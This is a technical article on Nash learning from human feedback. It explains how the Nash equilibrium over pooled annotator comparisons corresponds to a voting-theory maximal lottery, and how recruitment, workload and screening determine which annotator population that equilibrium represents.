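# Which population a Nash equilibrium over pooled annotator comparisons represents

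## Pairwise comparisons, preference models and the Nash equilibrium

Nash learning from human feedback is a family of methods for training language models on people's judgments of their answers. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and its developers then adjust it so that people like its answers better. For this second stage, the developers collect comparisons in which a person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Nash learning combines everyone's picks to estimate, for each pair of answers, the probability that a person prefers the first to the second, and treats these probabilities as the payoffs of a two-player game. Training then aims at the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Voting theorists have studied the same equilibrium since the 1960s as the maximal lottery,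 a way for a divided electorate to choose among options. The equilibrium depends on who made the comparisons and how many each person made.

### Comparisons and reward models

An *annotator*, also called a rater or labeler, is the person (or, in some projects, the language model) that compares responses. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how voting theory bears on model training, describes the usual procedure. An annotator sees a prompt x and two candidate responses, y and y', and marks the better one. Some projects have annotators rank a longer list, then break the ranking into pairs. Either way, the training set is a list of records, together called the *pool*. Each record contains a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, but not the annotator's name.

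The standard way to use a pool is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two steps. Developers first train a reward model, a network that gives each response y to a prompt x a single score r(x, y), so that score differences predict the annotators' picks. They usually use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which y beats y' with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(x,y) − r(x,y'))), so a response that scores one point higher is predicted to win about 73% of the time. In the second step, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model toward high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

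Giving each response a single score ranks all responses in one order, so if y beats y' more often than not, and y' beats y'', then y must beat y''. Pooled preferences can violate this rule even when every annotator is consistent.

### The Nash learning objective

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024; first circulated in 2023) proposes replacing the score with a *preference model*, a network that takes the prompt and both responses at once and estimates the preference probability P(y ≻ y' | x). The paper interprets this as the chance that "a randomly chosen human" prefers y to y'. The two directions add up to one, so P(y' ≻ y | x) = 1 − P(y ≻ y' | x), and the probability is 1/2 when the two responses are the same. Fitting the network is ordinary supervised learning on the pooled comparisons. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best fit equals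 the share of annotators, drawn from a distribution the paper calls ν, who prefer y to y'.

A policy π is a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses; a language model is one. Write P(π ≻ π') for the probability that a response sampled from π wins against a response sampled from π'. The objective is

π* = arg max over π of min over π' of P(π ≻ π').

The goal is to choose the policy whose worst match-up is as good as possible. One player picks π and receives P(π ≻ π'), and the other picks π' and receives 1 − P(π ≻ π'). No policy can guarantee more than 1/2, because the opponent can pick the same policy and tie. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that some policy receives at least 1/2 against every opponent, and this is the *equilibrium policy*. A policy can treat each prompt separately, so the game splits into one game per prompt, and the notation omits the prompt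 x from here on.

### The same game as an election

Voting theory works with a slightly different quantity. The *majority margin* M(y, y') is the share of people who prefer y minus the share who prefer y'. If 60% prefer y and 40% prefer y', the margin is 0.2. A response with a positive margin over every other response is a *Condorcet winner*. There may be none. Munos and colleagues give an example with three people, who rank three responses as follows:

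- first person: y₃, y₁, y₂
- second person: y₂, y₃, y₁
- third person: y₁, y₂, y₃

Two of the three prefer y₁ to y₂, two prefer y₂ to y₃, and two prefer y₃ to y₁. This is a *majority cycle*, and no set of scores can reproduce it.

A *maximal lottery* is a probability distribution over responses whose expected margin against every other distribution is zero or more. Germain Kreweras introduced the idea in 1965 and Peter Fishburn worked it out in 1984, and Halpern and colleagues note that others have since rediscovered it under different names, among them "von Neumann winner" in machine learning. It is the equilibrium of the game whose payoffs are the margins, and that game has the same equilibria as the Nash learning game. The reason takes two lines. When everyone prefers one response or the other, M(y, y') = 2P(y ≻ y') − 1, so

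P(y ≻ y') = 1/2 + M(y, y')/2.

Averaging both sides over y drawn from π and y' drawn from π' gives P(π ≻ π') = 1/2 + (expected margin of π over π')/2. A policy therefore wins at least half the time against every opponent exactly when its expected margin against every opponent is at least zero. For one prompt, a finite list of responses and no other terms in the objective, the equilibrium policy is a maximal lottery. This policy is usually unique, except when there are exact ties. If a pool splits evenly between two responses, for example, every mixture of the two is an equilibrium.

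Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that the identity still holds when some people have no preference, if each of them counts as half a vote for each side. The payoff is then the share who prefer a plus half the share who are indifferent. If 30% prefer a, 10% prefer b and 60% are indifferent, the payoff is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, and the margin is 0.2. Many annotation forms have no "tie" button, but if indifferent annotators pick at random, the recorded share choosing a is still 0.6. Their picks aren't random if they tend to choose whichever response comes first, so Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend shuffling the order. A population with strong opinions split 60 to 40 also gives a payoff of 0.6, so the game cannot distinguish a mostly indifferent population from a sharply divided one.

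### Two cases worked out

Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example in which five people choose a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue has a margin of 3/5 − 2/5 = 0.2 over red and the same over green, so blue is the Condorcet winner. A policy that always answers "blue" has an expected margin of 0.2 against any opponent that never says blue, and zero against a copy of itself. A policy that puts any probability on red or green has a negative expected margin against "always blue". The equilibrium therefore puts all its probability on blue, although two of the five people rank it last. It would do the same if the margin were 0.02. To test whether training reaches this equilibrium, they fine-tuned a small open model, Gemma 2 2B, on 2,048 synthetic comparisons from this population with a Nash-type self-play method. The model learned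 to answer blue with probability close to one.

Cycles force the equilibrium to mix. Take a population with these rankings:

| Share of annotators | Ranking, best first |
| --- | --- |
| 40% | a, b, c |
| 35% | b, c, a |
| 25% | c, a, b |

The first and third groups prefer a to b, so M(a, b) = 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. In the same way M(b, c) = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50 and M(c, a) = 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. Any lottery that leaves out one of the three responses loses to one of the others, so all three must have positive probability, and each of them must have an expected margin of exactly zero against the equilibrium. (If one did better than zero, the opponent would play it and win.) Write p for the equilibrium probabilities. The condition for a is 0.30·p(b) = 0.20·p(c), and the condition for b is 0.30·p(a) = 0.50·p(c). Together they give

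p(a) : p(b) : p(c) = M(b, c) : M(c, a) : M(a, b) = 0.50 : 0.20 : 0.30.

In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Here the margins sum to one, so the probabilities are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30. The probability of a depends on the margin between b and c because c is the only response that beats a. The more heavily b beats c, the riskier it is to play c, and the safer it is to play a.

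The rule also makes it easy to check an example that Munos and colleagues offer in favour of their method. Their population has three types of people, each of whom has a preference between one pair of responses and is indifferent about the other pairs. Type 1 prefers y₂ to y₁, type 2 prefers y₁ to y₃, and type 3 prefers y₃ to y₂. With equal numbers of each type, the equilibrium gives every response a probability of one third. They argue that this suits a diverse population better than the single response that reward maximisation would select, and that the equilibrium changes smoothly when the proportions shift a little. Both points hold, but the response a group favours can gain probability when the group shrinks. If type 1 falls to 30% of the population and the other two types grow to 35% each, the half-votes from indifferent people cancel, and the margins are 0.30 for y₂ over y₁, 0.35 for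 y₁ over y₃ and 0.35 for y₃ over y₂. The equilibrium is then 0.35 on y₁, 0.35 on y₂ and 0.30 on y₃. The probability of y₂, which type 1 favours, has risen, while the probability of y₃, about which type 1 has no opinion, has fallen. An even spread over responses is therefore weak evidence that each group has its share of the outcome.

### The penalised game used in practice

Actual training adds a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy* μ, normally the model as it stood before this stage. One motive is accuracy: the preference model is most reliable on responses like those in its training data, and μ often produced those. Munos and colleagues measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π, μ), the average under π of log(π(y)/μ(y)), and change the payoff to

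P(π ≻ π') − τ·KL(π, μ) + τ·KL(π', μ),

where τ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Each player now pays for its own distance from μ. They prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium, so the penalty also removes the ambiguity that ties cause.

The equilibrium has a compact description. Against a fixed opponent π', the best reply weighs each response by its probability under μ and by the exponential of its win rate against π', divided by τ. At the equilibrium both players use the same policy, which leaves

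π(y) ∝ μ(y)·exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ),

where P(y ≻ π) is the probability that y beats a response drawn from π itself. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, writes the single-model case in the same form. The policy appears on both sides, so in general an algorithm has to search for it.

If there are only two responses and 60% of the pool prefers a to b, a's win rate against π exceeds b's by 0.1, however π divides its probability. At equilibrium, the odds of a against b under π are therefore the odds under μ times e^(0.1/τ). At τ = 0.1 that factor is about 2.7. If μ gives the two responses equal probability, a ends up with 73%. If μ gives a only 10%, a ends up with 23%, even though a majority prefers it and the unpenalised equilibrium would always choose it. At τ = 0.01 the factor exceeds 20,000, and a gets more than 99.9% in both cases. For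 moderate τ, the equilibrium reflects both the annotators and the reference model.

The original algorithm, Nash-MD, approaches this fixed point by repeatedly blending the current policy with μ, finding how often each response beats the blend, and raising the probability of the responses that win most. Munos and colleagues prove that the divergence from the equilibrium after T steps is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)) for an idealised policy that stores a separate probability for every response. They tested a neural version on summarising online posts, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as judge. One setting beat a reward-trained model in 59.8% of comparisons, but they do not claim the comparison is fair, because the two methods relied on different learned models.

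Later work has kept the same equilibrium as its target and mostly changed the algorithm for reaching it. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) lists two 2025 algorithms, MPO and EGPO, among those that aim at it. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extended the game to several opponents, and *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) added deliberate exploration of new responses. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Direct Nash Optimization, a popular method in which a language model rates each response separately and the ratings are used in place of win rates. They point out that the practical version does not inherit the convergence guarantees. Statements about the equilibrium therefore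 describe what such training aims at, and a given model may be some way from it.

### A randomly chosen human

Everything above takes the preference probabilities as given, but the literature differs on whose preferences they describe. Munos and colleagues call ν a distribution over humans. In the survey by Halpern and colleagues, the annotator comes from a "target population". Maura-Rivero and colleagues state their theorem for an individual picked uniformly from society, and add in their closing remarks that the data must come from a representative sample. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a mathematical survey, is the most cautious and attributes P to whatever "oracle" produced the preferences in the dataset.

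The algebra is the same under all four descriptions, but in a real training run only the last is true by construction, because a preference model can fit only the comparisons that somebody made. The equilibrium is a maximal lottery for some electorate, and the developers may never have written down which one. Defining P(y ≻ y') as the chance that a randomly chosen human prefers y does not specify which population that human comes from.

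## How pooling turns annotators into majority margins

Before pooling, each row of the data holds an annotator, a prompt, a pair of responses and a choice. Suppose five annotators each compare all three pairs among the responses a, b and c to a single prompt. Annotators 1, 2 and 3 rank a first, b second and c third, and annotators 4 and 5 have the opposite ranking. Their work fills fifteen rows, and five of these concern a and b:

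| Annotator | Pair | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | a, b | a |
| 2 | a, b | a |
| 3 | a, b | a |
| 4 | a, b | b |
| 5 | a, b | b |

The developers delete the annotator column, which leaves three copies of the record "a beat b" and two of "b beat a". Dividing wins by comparisons gives P(a ≻ b) = 3/5 = 0.6, and the margin is (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) computes the maximal lottery from these counts. A neural preference model does not explicitly do this division. Annotators compare only a small fraction of the possible pairs, so the model estimates most of the win shares from similar prompts and responses.

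The resulting probability is a weighted average over the population. Write σ(r) for the share of annotators who hold ranking r. The list of all these shares is the *profile*. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, write the preference probability as

P(y ≻ y') = Σ σ(r) · 1[r places y above y'],

where the sum runs over all rankings and the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. Every annotator contributes a 1 or a 0 to each pair, and pooling averages these numbers. The formula assumes that the same mix of people judges every pair. If some people supply more comparisons than others, σ(r) is the share of comparisons that come from people with ranking r.

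Nash learning uses P and no other information about the annotators. The penalised version adds the reference policy μ and the penalty strength τ, but neither depends on who made the comparisons. Two populations with the same P therefore have the same equilibrium. Voting theorists call a rule *C2* if it needs only the margins, after a classification that Peter Fishburn published in 1977. A *C1* rule needs only the winner of each pair. Some well-known rules need more than the margins, such as *random dictatorship*, which picks an annotator at random and plays that person's favourite. Kim and colleagues prove that no algorithm that uses only P can reproduce it.

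### Two populations with the same margins

Profile A below is the five-person example written as percentages, and profile B is a different population.

| Ranking, best first | Profile A | Profile B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a, b, c | 60% | 20% |
| b, a, c | 0% | 40% |
| c, a, b | 0% | 40% |
| c, b, a | 40% | 0% |

In profile A, only the 60% who rank a, b, c prefer a to b, a to c or b to c, so all three probabilities are 0.6. In profile B, the groups in the first and third rows (20% + 40%) prefer a to b, and those in the first and second rows (20% + 40%) prefer both a and b to c, so all three probabilities are again 0.6. If five people represent each population and each person compares every pair, the two sets of fifteen comparisons are identical without the annotator column.

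Response a has a margin of 0.2 over each rival, so both equilibria always play a. In profile A, this policy is a win for the majority, giving 60% of people their favourite and 40% their last choice. In profile B, the same policy is a compromise, because only 20% of people rank a first but the other 80% rank it second.

This can happen because annotators with opposite rankings, such as a, b, c and c, b, a, disagree on every pair, so together they add nothing to any margin. Suppose we remove 40% of the population from each of these two rankings in profile A, leaving only 20% who rank a, b, c. If we replace them with 40% who rank b, a, c and 40% who rank c, a, b, which are also opposites, we get profile B. With three responses, every change to a population that leaves the margins unchanged is a combination of swaps like this one.

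Kim and colleagues use a similar pair of populations in their proof about random dictatorship. In both, two thirds of people prefer y₁ to y₂, two thirds prefer y₁ to y₃, and two thirds prefer y₂ to y₃. In one population, each response is the favourite of a third. In the other, two thirds favour y₁, one third favour y₃ and nobody favours y₂. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) has an example with 900 voters and the same three proportions, but there y₂ is the favourite of a third and y₃ of nobody.

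### Counting what the margins leave open

With m responses there are m! possible rankings. Their shares must add up to one, so a profile has m! − 1 free numbers, and *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) treats it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. The pool yields one probability for each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs.

| Responses | Free shares in the profile | Pairwise probabilities |
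| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 23 | 6 |
| 5 | 119 | 10 |
| 10 | 3,628,799 | 45 |

The preference probabilities determine the profile when there are two responses, but usually not when there are three or more. One exception is when everyone prefers a to b and b to c, because everyone must then hold the ranking a, b, c.

The cyclic population from the previous section is a less obvious exception. In it, 40% of annotators rank a, b, c; 35% rank b, c, a; and 25% rank c, a, b. A consistent person can agree with at most two of the statements "a beats b", "b beats c" and "c beats a", so the three probabilities cannot add up to more than 2. Here they add up to exactly 2 (0.65 + 0.75 + 0.60), so every annotator must agree with exactly two of the statements, and only those three rankings do. The shares then follow by subtraction. For example, only the people who rank c, a, b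 reject "b beats c", so they make up 1 − 0.75 = 25%.

Such cases lie at the edge of what consistent people can produce. Away from the edge, many profiles fit the same probabilities. If every pair splits 50–50, the population may hold all rankings in equal numbers, or half of it may rank one response first while the other half ranks the same response last. Assuming more structure does not necessarily help. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Tatli, Chen and Vinayak that the profile also cannot be recovered from pooled comparisons in a spatial model, where each response is a point and people prefer the points nearest to them.

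### Which margins some electorate can produce

McGarvey proved in 1953 that every pattern of majority wins, losses and ties can come from voters with consistent rankings. His proof adds two voters for each pair in which a should beat b. The first ranks a first, b second and then the remaining responses in some order. The second ranks the remaining responses first, in reverse order, then a, then b. The two voters agree that a is better than b and disagree about every other pair, so a gains two votes over b and no other margin changes.

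Debord later extended the result to cover the size of each majority as well as its direction, by adding as many of these couples as the desired margin requires. *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) gives the exact condition. Counted in votes, the margins must be all even or all odd, and they must be even if any pair is tied. This condition is necessary because when n people judge a pair, wins and losses add up to n, so their difference is odd exactly when n is odd.

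The construction can produce a third population with the margins of profiles A and B. In an electorate of ten, a margin of 0.2 is two votes, so each pair needs one couple:

- for a over b: a, b, c and c, a, b
- for a over c: a, c, b and b, a, c
- for b over c: b, c, a and a, b, c

That makes six people. The remaining four can be people with opposite rankings, for example two who rank a, c, b and two who rank b, c, a, which leaves the margins at two votes. In this electorate, a is the favourite of 50%, b of 40% and c of 10%, whereas c was the favourite of 40% in profiles A and B.

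The theorems guarantee that some electorate could produce any pattern of majorities, but they give no reason to think that electorate resembles the annotators who made the comparisons. They also provide little information about how large or varied the actual electorate was. McGarvey's method may need as many as n(n − 1) voters for n options, and Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues (2017), in *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting*, report that later constructions cut the number to the order of n/log n. Three voters can produce any tie-free pattern of majorities among up to seven responses, so cycles among seven responses could come from three people or from three million.

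Debord's theorem does not fix the size of the electorate, so it restricts the margins as shares of the electorate only indirectly. The three probabilities still cannot sum to more than 2, so a three-way cycle with equal margins cannot have margins above one third. But the ratios between margins are unrestricted, and the unpenalised equilibrium depends only on these ratios, because multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number does not change anyone's best strategy.

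### What disappears from the data

Deleting the annotator column removes the record of which answers came from the same person. In profile A, 60% of people prefer both a to b and b to c, compared with only 20% in profile B. Keeping the column would not help with people who supply a single comparison, since they have no other answers to link it to. Gölz and colleagues point out that developers cannot sort unlabelled users into clusters and estimate what each cluster wants when each user may give only one comparison.

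The links matter most across prompts. Take five prompts with two responses each, and suppose that on every prompt 60% of people prefer one response and 40% prefer the other. The equilibrium plays the majority's choice on all five. If the same 40% are in the minority each time, they never get the response they prefer. Suppose instead that the population is divided into five equal groups, and a different pair of groups forms the minority on each prompt, so that every group is in the minority twice. Everyone then gets their preferred response on three of the five prompts. The pooled probabilities are the same in both cases, so a developer who has only the pool cannot tell whether the policy leaves out a permanent minority.

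Pooling also removes information about group membership. A 60% win rate for a over b may come from a large group that unanimously prefers a and a small group that unanimously prefers b, or from two groups that each split 60–40, in which case group membership is unrelated to the disagreement. Some training methods recover part of this information by keeping group labels, using richer questions, or inferring limits on group sizes.

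If annotators always choose the response they like better, the data don't record how strongly they prefer it. If they choose with some randomness, the data do reflect strength, because people with strong preferences choose more consistently than people with weak ones. Averaging over people obscures this information. Suppose each person follows the Bradley–Terry formula with their own rewards. In one population, 70% prefer a by one point and 30% prefer b by five points. The first group picks a 73.1% of the time and the second 0.7% of the time, so a wins about 51.4% of comparisons, yet the average reward is 0.8 points higher for b. A population in which everyone prefers a by about 0.05 points produces the same 51.4%. Halpern and colleagues state the general result that, unless the chance of picking a response rises linearly with the difference in reward, identical win rates can come from populations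 with different average rewards, even when there are only two responses.

Gölz and colleagues calculated how much pooling can lower average utility. In their model, each person's utility for a response lies between 0 and 1, and a number β sets how reliably people pick the response they value more. At β = 5, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time. Even then, if each person gives only one comparison, no training method can guarantee every population more than about 40% of its highest achievable average utility. Nash learning attains the best possible guarantee as β grows. The loss is therefore a reason to collect more comparisons from each person rather than to use a different method on the same pool.

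### Majority vote before training

Some projects discard more information by asking several annotators about the same pair and keeping only the majority's choice as the label. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems do this and treat the disagreement as noise. If the whole population votes, a 51% majority and a unanimous one both become a win rate of 100%. All margins are then 1, −1 or, for a tie, 0.

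If there is a Condorcet winner, it remains one after this change, so the unpenalised equilibrium stays the same. In a cycle, the equilibrium changes. For the cyclic population above, the original equilibrium plays a, b and c with probabilities 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30. Majority voting makes all three margins equal to 1, so the new equilibrium plays each response with probability one third. This is the equilibrium of a population split evenly between the three rankings, not of the population that supplied the comparisons.

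Voting theorists have also studied this version. Brandl and colleagues note that Kreweras, who introduced maximal lotteries, kept only the sign of each margin, and that Fishburn's definition allows either version. *The Metric Distortion of Randomized Social Choice Functions* (2024) analyses C1 lotteries, which depend only on the direction of each majority. The two versions can respond differently when the population changes. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which applies the lottery to comparisons between AI models, gives an example where the margin-based lottery shifts between two nearby populations even though every majority points the same way. With majority-vote labels, both populations would have the same equilibrium.

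The effect of majority voting depends on the number of annotators per pair. If a population is split 60–40 and three people drawn from it vote on each pair, the majority's side wins with probability 0.6³ + 3 · 0.6² · 0.4 = 0.648. A preference model that learns from many similar pairs would estimate 0.648 instead of 0.6. In the cycle, three-person votes move the equilibrium probabilities only to about 0.48, 0.21 and 0.31. With large panels, each probability approaches one third.

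The penalty for leaving the reference policy makes the size of a margin matter even without a cycle. In the earlier two-response example, with a 60% majority for a and τ = 0.1, training raised the probability of a from 10% under the reference policy to 23%. If a vote of the whole population decides each label instead, a's win rate becomes 100%, the factor on its odds rises from about 2.7 to e^(0.5/0.1), or about 148, and its probability after training is 94%. The penalty gives a narrow majority less influence than a wide one, and majority-vote labels remove that difference.

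### The case for discarding identity

Voting theory gives a fairness reason to ignore who cast which vote. A rule is *anonymous* if swapping two voters' ballots never changes the outcome, and a rule that isn't anonymous gives some people more say because of who they are. *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* treats anonymity as a basic condition of fairness between voters and gives an equivalent form, that two elections must have the same outcome if each ranking has the same number of supporters in both.

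Anonymity justifies deleting names, but it does not require separating one person's answers from each other. Profiles A and B contain no names, yet an anonymous rule can still treat them differently. Random dictatorship, for example, chooses option a 60% of the time in profile A and 20% in profile B. Developers could replace each name with a random code and keep each person's answers linked.

Privacy is a better reason to remove the links. Twenty choices between two responses have more than a million possible patterns, so a long list of someone's answers can identify them even without a name. If the prompts concern politics, religion or health, the list also reveals things the person may not want to share. Group labels carry a similar risk, and a developer can use them to favour a group as well as to check whether it is missing.

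A good rule may also need only the margins. Brandl and colleagues consider rules that may use the entire profile, and impose two conditions, one about merging electorates and one about adding variants of an existing response. Only the maximal lottery satisfies both, and it depends only on the margins. Someone who accepts the conditions can therefore choose the policy from the margins alone, though they would still need the rest of the profile to find out whom the policy serves. Cost is another reason to use margins, since single comparisons are cheaper to collect than full rankings of many responses.

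None of these arguments shows that the annotators are the right people. Without the annotator column, every comparison counts equally, so people who supplied more comparisons count for more. A developer who later learns that a group was missing, or that a few people did most of the work, can no longer correct the weights.

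## Who is in the pool: recruitment, workload and model judges

The "randomly chosen human" comes from the annotator distribution ν. In a real project, an annotator's probability under ν is their share of the comparisons in the pool. Recruitment determines who can appear in the pool, screening removes some of those people, and workload sets the weights of the rest. Developers lose these weights when they delete the annotator column. Munos and colleagues expect a preference model to depend much less than a reward model on which responses the annotators compared, but both models depend on ν.

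Suppose 100 annotators judge pairs in which response a is short and response b is detailed. Sixty of them always prefer a and label 10 pairs each. The other forty always prefer b and label 30 pairs each. Response a wins 60 · 10 = 600 comparisons and b wins 40 · 30 = 1,200, so P(a ≻ b) = 600/1,800 = 1/3. The equilibrium always plays b, although 60% of the annotators prefer a. If the forty had labelled 15 pairs each, the pool would be tied. The penalised game has the same problem. With τ = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives both responses equal probability, its equilibrium plays a 16% of the time, compared with 73% if every annotator had equal weight.

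Unequal workloads are harmless when they have nothing to do with preferences. Write n_i for the number of comparisons annotator i supplies and p_i for the share of them that favour a. The pooled probability is then

P(a ≻ b) = Σ n_i·p_i / Σ n_i = (average of p_i) + (covariance of n_i and p_i)/(average of n_i).

In the example, the average of p_i is 0.6, the average workload is 18 and the covariance is −4.8, which gives 0.6 − 4.8/18 ≈ 0.33. The covariance would be zero if busy annotators had the same tastes, on average, as everyone else. Their tastes may differ if a project pays per task, because fast workers then supply more of the data and might also prefer responses that take less time to read.

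### Who supplied the data in well-known projects

Munos and colleagues trained their preference model on 92,820 comparisons of summaries from an earlier OpenAI dataset, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020). OpenAI used its next large collection to train InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model documented in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022). Anthropic's equivalent is the helpful-and-harmless dataset from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022). PRISM, from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024), and Meta's Community Alignment, from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025), are later datasets intended to include a wider range of annotators.

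| Dataset | Annotators | Where they come from | How the project selected them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI summaries | Contractors from Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge | 45% American, 30% Filipino (survey of 21) | Speed and agreement with researchers |
| InstructGPT | About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American (survey of 19) | Screening test, including agreement with researchers |
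| Anthropic | About 30 regular workers and a larger occasional group | Mainly the United States | Spot checks of their writing |
| PRISM | 1,500 participants | Born in 75 countries | Quotas by country and demographic group |
| Community Alignment | Annotators for 233,319 comparisons | United States, France, Italy, Brazil, India | Balance on age, gender and ethnicity |

The "randomly chosen human" in the first Nash learning experiment was therefore a contractor whom OpenAI had trained to judge summaries. Stiennon and colleagues gave new annotators immediate feedback on which summary the researchers had chosen and why, kept those who passed a threshold for speed and agreement, and fired the lowest performers during the project. On one subset of the data, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. None of the 21 survey respondents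 was 60 or older.

Anthropic's data has the most uneven workload on record among these projects. Bai and colleagues recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small paid tasks, and found that roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data, so each had, on average, 4% of the total weight. The researchers reviewed these workers' writing and kept the best workers for regular work, alongside a similar number of freelancers from Upwork. In a typical week, the MTurk workers supplied 80–85% of this group's comparisons, so each had, on average, four to six times the weight of a freelancer. Bai and colleagues attribute the difference partly to pay, because MTurk workers earned by the task and freelancers by the hour.

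The regular workers were also younger than the occasional ones. In a survey, 25 of 28 regular workers (89%) were under 45, compared with 68 of 115 occasional workers (59%). Workers also marked how strongly they preferred a response, and Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison with the weakest mark. A worker who was often unsure therefore counted for less than a decisive one who judged the same number of pairs.

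The training loss can change the weights too. InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of four contains 6 comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so if every comparison counted equally, a ranking of nine would carry six times the weight of a ranking of four. Ouyang and colleagues divided the loss for each ranking by its number of comparisons, which gives every ranking the same weight. ν then weights each annotator by the number of rankings they did.

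PRISM comes closest to equal workloads. Kirk and colleagues asked each participant for six conversations with language models, and collected 8,011 conversations from 1,500 people. They recruited on Prolific, a platform for research participants, and ran 33 separate country studies with quotas to stop the countries with the most workers from dominating. Even so, the United States and the United Kingdom supplied 300 participants each, or 40% of the sample, though the two countries have only about 5% of the world's population. All participants spoke English, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is disproportionately white, Western and educated.

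Developers now publish less about their annotators than they did in 2022. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement between annotators, cites an analysis that found developers of major models had virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds after that year. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documents, quotes Anthropic's statement for Claude 3 that it works with "several data work platforms" that engage and manage the workers, and reports a similar statement for Claude 4. Outsiders cannot estimate ν from such statements. Researchers who need linked answers have few datasets, and *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised training, returned to the PRISM data for this reason. However, HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset that originally contained only the mean score from five annotators per response, added their individual scores in a later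 release.

### What screening does to the weights

Screening annotators for agreement with the researchers also selects for the researchers' preferences, at least on questions where reasonable people differ. Suppose 40% of applicants prefer response a, as the researchers do, and agree with the researchers on 80% of test questions. The other 60% prefer b and agree with the researchers on 70%. The project hires anyone who matches the researchers on at least 15 of 20 questions. About 80% of the first group and 42% of the second pass, so the first group makes up 0.32/(0.32 + 0.25) = 56% of those hired. Most of the annotators therefore prefer a, even though most applicants preferred b.

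To choose labelers for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues looked at applicants' agreement on rankings, their agreement on which texts were sensitive, the quality of their sample answers, and the groups for whom they said they could spot offensive content. They applied a soft cutoff of 75% to the two agreement measures and made the final choice subjectively. They acknowledged that, as a result, "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study".

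*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) uses this passage as an example of the "extension" model, in which annotators apply the designers' judgment to more cases than the designers could label themselves. In the paper's other two models, annotators provide evidence or have authority of their own. Screening for agreement makes sense under extension, but it biases the sample if annotators are supposed to represent a population.

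The evidence on how much screening matters is mixed. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed highly inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They argue that many recorded choices are not preferences, because people answer questions on which they have no settled view. If so, the filter removes noise, but it also gives some people zero weight, and the inconsistency they found tended in one direction.

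An experiment by Ouyang and colleagues suggests smaller effects. They split their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of annotators they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of the left-out group with 69.6%. But all the annotators had passed the same test, so the experiment can't show how they differ from people who failed it.

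### Measured differences between groups

A skewed ν matters only if overweighted people have different preferences from underweighted people. Kirk and colleagues tested this by converting PRISM's ratings into pairwise wins and ranking 21 language models. To limit the effect of topics, they used the 1,246 participants who had equal numbers of neutral, values-based and controversial conversations. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, LLaMA 7B fell seven in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Part of this variation is probably noise, because rankings from random samples of 100 people also varied considerably.

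Their second test bears more directly on whom a trained model serves. They repeatedly drew groups of 100 people, either from a representative sample or only from men, only from white participants, or only from people aged 45 and over. They used each group's average ratings to choose one model, then measured how much the rest of the population liked it. In the American data, the all-male groups tended to choose models that the whole sample liked less. The all-white groups chose models that did slightly better for the population as a whole than representative groups did, but non-white participants were worse off, which a check on average satisfaction would have missed.

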